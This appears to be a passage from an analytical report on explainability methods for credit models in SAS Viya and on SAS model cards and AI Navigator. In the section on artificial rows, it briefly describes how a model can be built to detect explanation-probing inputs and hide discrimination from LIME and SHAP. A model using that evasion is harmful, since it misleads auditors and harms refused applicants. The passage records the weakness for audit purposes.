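TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for forests and gradient boosting models. Programmers have had access to it since April 2023, but it was not in Model Studio in February 2024. A lender that has to defend individual refusals and whose champion model is a gradient boosting model should probably have a programmer run TreeSHAP.

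### Two applicants for home equity credit

In 2020, Güneş and colleagues demonstrated the tools on 10,459 real applications for home equity lines of credit. About 52 percent of the applicants were labeled "bad", meaning they were at least 90 days late with a payment within two years. A gradient boosting model with 23 inputs misclassified 27.8 percent of the test cases, compared with about 48 percent if every applicant had been classified as bad.

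The partial dependence plots looked sensible. Predicted risk fell as the external credit score rose, and as the average age of an applicant's accounts increased from 50 to 100 months. Beyond 100 months, the risk rose slightly and then levelled off, which Güneş and colleagues attributed to a lack of data in that range.

The model correctly predicted that applicant 8351 would be bad, with a probability of 0.965. In the LIME explanation, two factors lowered the predicted risk: one account that had at some point been 60 or more days overdue, and a record of "Never Delinquent". These contradict each other, and a seriously overdue account should hardly count in someone's favour. Güneş and colleagues don't mention this, but a loan officer seeing this explanation would have good reason to check the data.

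The model predicted a high risk of 0.904 for applicant 4129, who turned out to be a good payer. Kernel SHAP attributed the high risk mainly to the applicant's external credit score of 62, having only five satisfactory accounts, and the fact that only 67 percent of the applicant's accounts had never been delinquent. Güneş and colleagues argue that the five largest contributions don't match the confidence of the prediction, and that this mismatch could be a warning sign.

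I'd expect a loan officer to miss the warning, and it may not be one.

The reasons all sound plausible. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is about 0.38 here if the average is near 0.52. If the top five inputs account for only part of that, the other 18 account for the rest, so the evidence is spread out but not necessarily weak. Güneş and colleagues also knew the outcome when they read the plot. To show that the sign works, they would have to count how often correct predictions produce a similar plot.

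### Applicants who could not exist

These local methods and partial dependence all score artificial rows. LIME and Kernel SHAP vary each input independently, while partial dependence and HyperSHAP put chosen values into the rows of other observations. When inputs are correlated, some of these rows are impossible, such as an applicant whose accounts are 100 months old on average but whose oldest account is 40 months old. The training data contains no such applicants, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable, but they still affect the explanation.

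Güneş and colleagues say that Shapley values eliminate the bias that correlated inputs cause in regression coefficients. Averaging over all orders of the inputs stops the credit from depending on which input comes first, but it doesn't remove applicants with impossible combinations of input values from the calculation.

Someone can also deliberately use the artificial rows to hide a model's bias. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that could distinguish artificial rows from real ones. The models discriminated against real people but used a harmless input on the artificial rows, so LIME and SHAP explanations could fail to show the discrimination. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, still lists this weakness for both methods. HyperSHAP might be vulnerable too, since it also scores artificial rows. A lender has little reason to build such a model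 for its own use, but it might buy one from a seller who wants to hide the bias. This technique would be less likely to work on Model Studio's bias report because the report scores real people.

### Methods that disagree

*Compute Shapley Values Using the HyperSHAP Method* and *Compute the Shapley Values (Kernel SHAP Method) Using the linearExplainer Action*, both in SAS's documentation, disagree even though they explain the same applicant with the same data and the same code for training the forest. The forest's predicted probability of bad credit is 0.

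| | HyperSHAP, depth 1 | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.072 | 0.173 |
| Age | −0.010 | −0.018 |
| Loan amount | −0.027 | −0.035 |
| Duration | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Co-applicant | −0.006 | −0.057 |
| Foreign worker | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| Job | −0.008 | −0.016 |

Kernel SHAP ranks the co-applicant input as the most important, while HyperSHAP ranks it fifth of six. The methods also differ on foreign-worker status, which could matter legally because a lender using HyperSHAP would conclude that this status played almost no part in the prediction. Each method's values add up to the prediction, so the sum can't show which method is closer to the truth.

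LIME and Kernel SHAP depend on random rows, so their results can also vary between runs. For Kernel SHAP, this can happen when the programmer doesn't set a seed, because the software then takes one from the computer's clock, according to SAS's *METHOD Statement*. HyperSHAP doesn't draw random rows, so it should give the same values, and the same errors, on every run.

### Recent research on reliability

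Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether SHAP or LIME is more stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP generally ranked inputs more consistently than LIME. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) also found LIME noisier. Its LIME explanations were more stable for random forests than for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, with stability scores of 0.79 and 0.64 respectively on German credit data.

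*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found the opposite, with LIME the most robust of three methods and Kernel SHAP the least, although LIME's explanations were less faithful to the model. Both findings can be true, because the studies use different tests and an explanation that barely responds to the model can be very stable.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that Kernel SHAP's values added up to the predictions almost perfectly in 3,240 explanations, but the method guarantees this, so it is not evidence of stability. LIME's local regressions had a median R² of 0.545, so they typically captured only about half of the variation in the model's predictions near the case being explained. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested both methods on bank and home equity data. When explaining a neural network,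 both scored below the study's robustness threshold of 0.5, and the study left them out of its main analysis.

None of these comparisons includes HyperSHAP, the method that Model Studio users actually get.

### Good enough for what?

*Model Interpretability in ML* (Hunt, 2021) defines interpretability as a person's ability to understand a model's behaviour, and treats an explanation as the answer to a question that depends on the context. This view is reasonable when a data scientist is looking for faults in a model, as with the contradictory record of applicant 8351. It is less convincing when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal, because an applicant who is given the wrong main reason may spend months fixing the wrong problem.

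The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. The 2020 SAS paper contains some evidence for this view. In its second case, a random forest that classified breast biopsies had a test error of 2.91 percent. After the plots showed simple, steadily rising effects, Güneş and colleagues trained a logistic regression with just three inputs, and its error was 4.37 percent. They still thought the forest was likely the better choice, because a clinician would guard against its mistakes. But the models made 6 and 9 errors on 206 test samples, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

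## Model cards: how they are made, marketed and received

Bias reports and Shapley values help only people who look at them and know how to read them. SAS built its model card to show the main results to managers and other non-specialists.

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which recommended that anyone releasing a model publish a one- or two-page record with it. The paper suggested nine sections, including intended use, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. The card would also give test results for each relevant group of people and for overlapping groups. The paper's example of bias that separate checks by sex and race miss comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The company hired only white women as secretaries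 and only Black men for factory work.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. SAS's card is mainly for people inside an organisation. SAS's *A Nutrition Label for AI Models* names data scientists, executives and end users among the card's readers, but they need access to the company's Viya environment, which a refused loan applicant does not have.

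SAS turned much of the model card into charts and filled many of its fields with data already in Viya. It also added a part on performance after deployment, which the original model card's nine sections lack, but SAS's card has no dedicated section for ethical considerations or for results by overlapping groups.

### Who fills in each field

SAS's *Creating a Model Nutrition Label* explains how to complete the model card for a model from Model Studio. The card has five main parts and a side panel that lists the people responsible.

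| Part | What software fills in | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Side panel | The modeler's name | Name the responsible person or group |
| Overview | Charts of accuracy at training; the most influential variables | Set thresholds and complete the other parts, which supply the rest |
| Model Usage | Nothing | Write the intended use, expected benefits, out-of-scope uses and limitations |
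| Data Summary | Number of rows and columns, size, completeness, privacy classifications | Start the analysis if the card asks for it; fill gaps in the description, tags and status |
| Model Summary | Target, algorithm, software version, accuracy on each portion of the data, variable importance | Flag a sensitive variable before training to get fairness figures |
| Model Audit | Accuracy, fairness and drift from the latest monitoring run | Supply data with true outcomes, set up monitoring and write alert rules |

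If the home equity lender registers its model without flagging the sex column, the card will show the model's accuracy and most important inputs but no fairness figures. To add them, the lender has to return to Model Studio, flag the column and run the pipeline again. If nobody has written down the model's limitations, the Overview will show "No" under "Limitations Documented".

The Model Audit part stays empty until someone sets up monitoring. Even then, it can show only drift in the incoming data until the lender learns who defaulted, which can take years.

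A "Yes" under "Limitations Documented" can also mislead, because models inherit their usage text from their project. A new model may show "Yes" because of limitations written for an older one.

### Who sets the pass mark

When SAS announced the card in April 2024, it described the main view as a "Pass/Fail" evaluation of a model's health. The customer sets the threshold for passing, so a 7.6-point gap between groups, as in SAS's loan-purpose example, would fail with a threshold of 5 points and pass with one of 10.

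SAS encourages users to adjust the thresholds to each use case, which is sensible because a missed tumour does more harm than a badly aimed advert. But the card prompts users to review their training thresholds after registration, when the training results already exist, so a team can see the model's score before choosing the threshold it has to meet. A manager who sees several passes should ask who set the thresholds and when.

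### Models built outside Model Studio

Viya can't track what a data scientist does in another environment, so Python users have to create the model card's contents with code. SAS's *Creating a Model Nutrition Label* (2024) lists ten steps for doing this with the python-sasctl package. Users save the model, describe its inputs and outputs, calculate its accuracy, generate the card's files and register everything in Model Manager. The seventh step measures bias, and users can skip it if they have no variable to assess. Someone still has to write the usage text and set up monitoring by hand.

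Since November 2024, SAS programmers have been able to create a full model card with an import macro, which is ready-made code that registers the model. SAS's *Creating a Model Nutrition Label* (2024) says that the macro requires the training table to calculate variable importance. The parameter for a sensitive variable is optional. SAS has also added a way to build a full card for models from Viya Workbench, a separate coding environment.

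Each of these routes lets a team produce a card with no fairness figures. SAS could make that choice more visible by asking for a reason whenever someone leaves the sensitive variable blank.

### The lighter card and the PDF

Before July 2026, a model without a full set of assessment metrics had no card. SAS now gives every model in Model Manager at least a lighter card, which consists of the Overview, Data Summary and Model Usage.

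The lighter card lacks the Model Summary, the Model Audit and the Overview's performance charts, so it has no standard place for accuracy, fairness, variable importance or drift. These are the fields that software fills best, so the rest of the card depends heavily on what people write. Teams can add their own charts from SAS Visual Analytics, Viya's reporting tool, but they have to decide what to measure and build the report themselves. They can also record whether a model is in validation, deployment, retraining or retirement.

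The same release made it easier to generate the metrics for a full card. According to SAS, users can generate them inside Model Manager for any classification or prediction model that uses tabular data.

SAS added PDF export in response to what it calls a "recurring request" to share cards outside Model Manager. It had been considering the feature since November 2024. The export menu lets users leave out sections, which is useful when a card contains confidential details. But a regulator or business partner who receives a PDF without fairness figures can't tell whether the lender never measured fairness or just removed that section.

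### What people leave blank

Research on public model cards, most of which are on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, gives some idea of which fields people neglect. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 of these cards and found that 74.3 percent had a completed section on training, but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations and 15.4 percent on evaluation. Just 2 percent covered environmental impact, and a tool had generated about 85 percent of those sections.

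*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found better documentation in its sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90 percent included evaluation metrics, and about 60 percent covered bias and fairness, although often superficially. The two studies' evaluation figures differ so much that their samples, or their standards for counting a section as complete, must have been very different. Both studies still found that developers document technical details more thoroughly than limitations.

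SAS's automation should largely solve the evaluation problem for models from Model Studio, because it adds their accuracy figures to the card, but it doesn't help with documenting limitations. *What's documented in AI?* found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers on Hugging Face an incentive to write them that a bank's own team lacks.

A language model could draft the missing text, but it would need source material. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested the effect of withholding some of the material about the model being described. Withholding the research paper left considerably more sections empty, while withholding configuration or tokenizer files made much less difference. A bank is unlikely to have a research paper about its loan model, but its answers to the questions in the Life Cycle Workflow could serve the same purpose,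 although somebody would still have to think about the model's limits and write them down first.

### "Nutrition labels" in five minutes

SAS has marketed its model cards as "nutrition labels" since April 2024, when it promised to generate them automatically. The comparison is flattering, because food manufacturers must list the nutrients that the law prescribes, while a Viya customer chooses which groups to compare and which results count as a pass.

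In August 2024, SAS claimed that a card communicating "performance, fairness, and transparency" takes five minutes to build. That may be realistic for the technical fields if the model was built in Model Studio and its developer has already flagged a sensitive variable. A complete card must take longer, because the Model Audit needs outcomes from after deployment. Five minutes is also probably too little time to think through the limitations of a loan model. SAS cited its presentation of the card before the US Congress as a sign of its confidence in the design, but a presentation doesn't test whether readers understand the card.

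On a marketing page, SAS quotes Reggie Townsend, who leads its ethics work, as calling its cards "the most robust, understandable and easy-to-use model cards in the industry". To support this claim, SAS would have to give the same readers several companies' cards and compare how well they understood the models.

According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Cards*, Amazon's card has a field for rating a model's risk as low, medium, high or unknown, and another for ethical considerations. SAS's tutorials describe neither field. Every edit to Amazon's card, apart from a change of approval status, creates a new version, so an auditor can see what the card contained at any point. Users can also export the card to PDF. However, much of it is free text, and users have to supply evaluation results as structured files. SAS's card takes less work for a model built in Viya, but Amazon's seems better suited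 to auditors, so a simple ranking would be difficult.

### From model cards to AI Navigator

SAS has since shifted its governance marketing to another product, AI Navigator. SiliconANGLE's *SAS expands agentic AI and governance capabilities with broad platform updates* (2026) treated AI Navigator, then in private preview, as central to SAS's announcements that April. SAS launched it as a standalone online service on October 5, 2026, with six months of free access.

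AI Navigator is an inventory of an organisation's AI, including agents and products from other companies. Lagonsin (2026), in *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance*, explains that a company with a customer service chatbot can register both the chatbot and the model behind it, such as Claude, and apply its policies to both. Partners such as the consultancy Protiviti supply "policy packs" with compliance guidelines, questions and risk classifications. The inventory and policy packs help a company find out what AI it has and which rules apply. Someone would still have to test whether the chatbot treats all customers equally.

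SAS now puts more emphasis on profit. Townsend calls governance "a growth driver" in the company's April 2026 announcement. SAS also cites research it conducted with IDC, a market research firm, which found that organisations with strong trust practices were 15 times more likely to report strong returns on AI. This is a correlation, and companies that already make money from AI may have more to spend on governance.

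Channel Insider's *SAS Introduces AI Navigator, Enhances SAS Viya* quotes Townsend as saying that the biggest risk to a governance programme is "a tool so complex that no one uses it". The full model card carries some of that risk because completing it can involve Model Studio, Model Manager and SAS Information Catalog, and changes in the catalog may require advanced permissions.

### What analysts think

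Few independent opinions on the card have been published, and most date from 2024. In Constellation Research's *SAS launches industry-focused models, Model cards that serve as AI nutrition labels*, the analyst Andy Thurai said that model cards and SAS's advisory service could help companies improve AI governance. But he said smaller startups such as Guardrails AI had much broader offerings, and many other vendors had already announced more advanced features. Thurai was commenting on an announcement, months before customers could try the card.

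Bloor Research called the card "fairly clearly a useful step forward" after its release, but pointed out that it was aimed at machine learning models and that generative AI needed something similar. The lighter card only partly addresses this criticism. Teams can now describe the purpose and limits of any model stored in Model Manager, but the card doesn't include a measure of how often a chatbot makes things up.

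Two other favourable comments carry less weight. Eric Gao, a research director at IDC, said that model cards "will be valuable for monitoring AI projects and promoting transparency". SAS published this quote in its April 2024 announcement, before the card was available, and reused it in the August blog post. In *Implementing Trustworthy AI Models by Generating Comprehensive Model Cards Using Model Managers*, a summary of a SAS webinar for the research firm QKS, Phukon (2024) writes that the card "is considered to be highly robust, understandable, and easy to use". The wording is so close to Townsend's that it is probably SAS's own view of its product.

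Analysts' rankings cover much more than these three tools. The most relevant is Chartis' *AI Governance Solutions, 2025* (2026), which names SAS a "category leader" among nearly 30 vendors. SAS scored highest for model management (4.5) and lowest for model coverage (3.9), the category in which Chartis discusses bias detection. Chartis praises Viya's explainability and bias detection but doesn't score them separately. Its assessments draw on customer surveys and expert interviews as well as vendor briefings, but they don't show whether a particular bias measure or explanation is accurate.

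Other firms rank broader or different products:

- Forrester gave Viya the highest possible score for model governance in its 2024 comparison of 14 AI platforms, according to SAS.
- Gartner named SAS a leader in "decision intelligence" in January 2026, as SAS announced. This category covers software for modelling and automating business decisions.
- Gartner also published a ranking of AI governance platforms in June 2026. SAS is not among the 13 vendors that IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* names from the chart. AI Navigator was not yet on general sale, so its absence is weak evidence against SAS.
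- IDC named SAS a "Major Player" in platforms for AI agents in November 2026, according to SAS (2026). In IDC's rankings this is one step below "Leader".

### What customers think

There is little public evidence from customers about model cards. SAS and the analysts name several organisations, but those organisations' statements concern other products. PZU, a Polish insurer, praised its conversations with SAS about AI governance. READDI, a non-profit that develops antiviral treatments, uses Viya to identify promising molecules. Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital that runs an AI ethics lab with SAS, tested AI Navigator and called it "a promising foundation".

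SAS's tutorial on the model card has dozens of enthusiastic comments. Most are one sentence long, and none describes a card the commenter made. "Very Fancy and useful for accessing AI" (apparently meaning "assessing") appears three times. These comments are weak evidence that anyone uses the card. The recurring requests for PDF export are better evidence, even though SAS is the source for them, because people who never open a card have little reason to ask for a way to share it.

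There is stronger evidence that people use the explanation tools. The forum user who wanted to inspect the customers at highest risk and the one who got a negative intercept from HyperSHAP were both trying to explain their own models. Their posts show that people outside SAS use these tools for real work and can need an expert's help to get or understand an answer.
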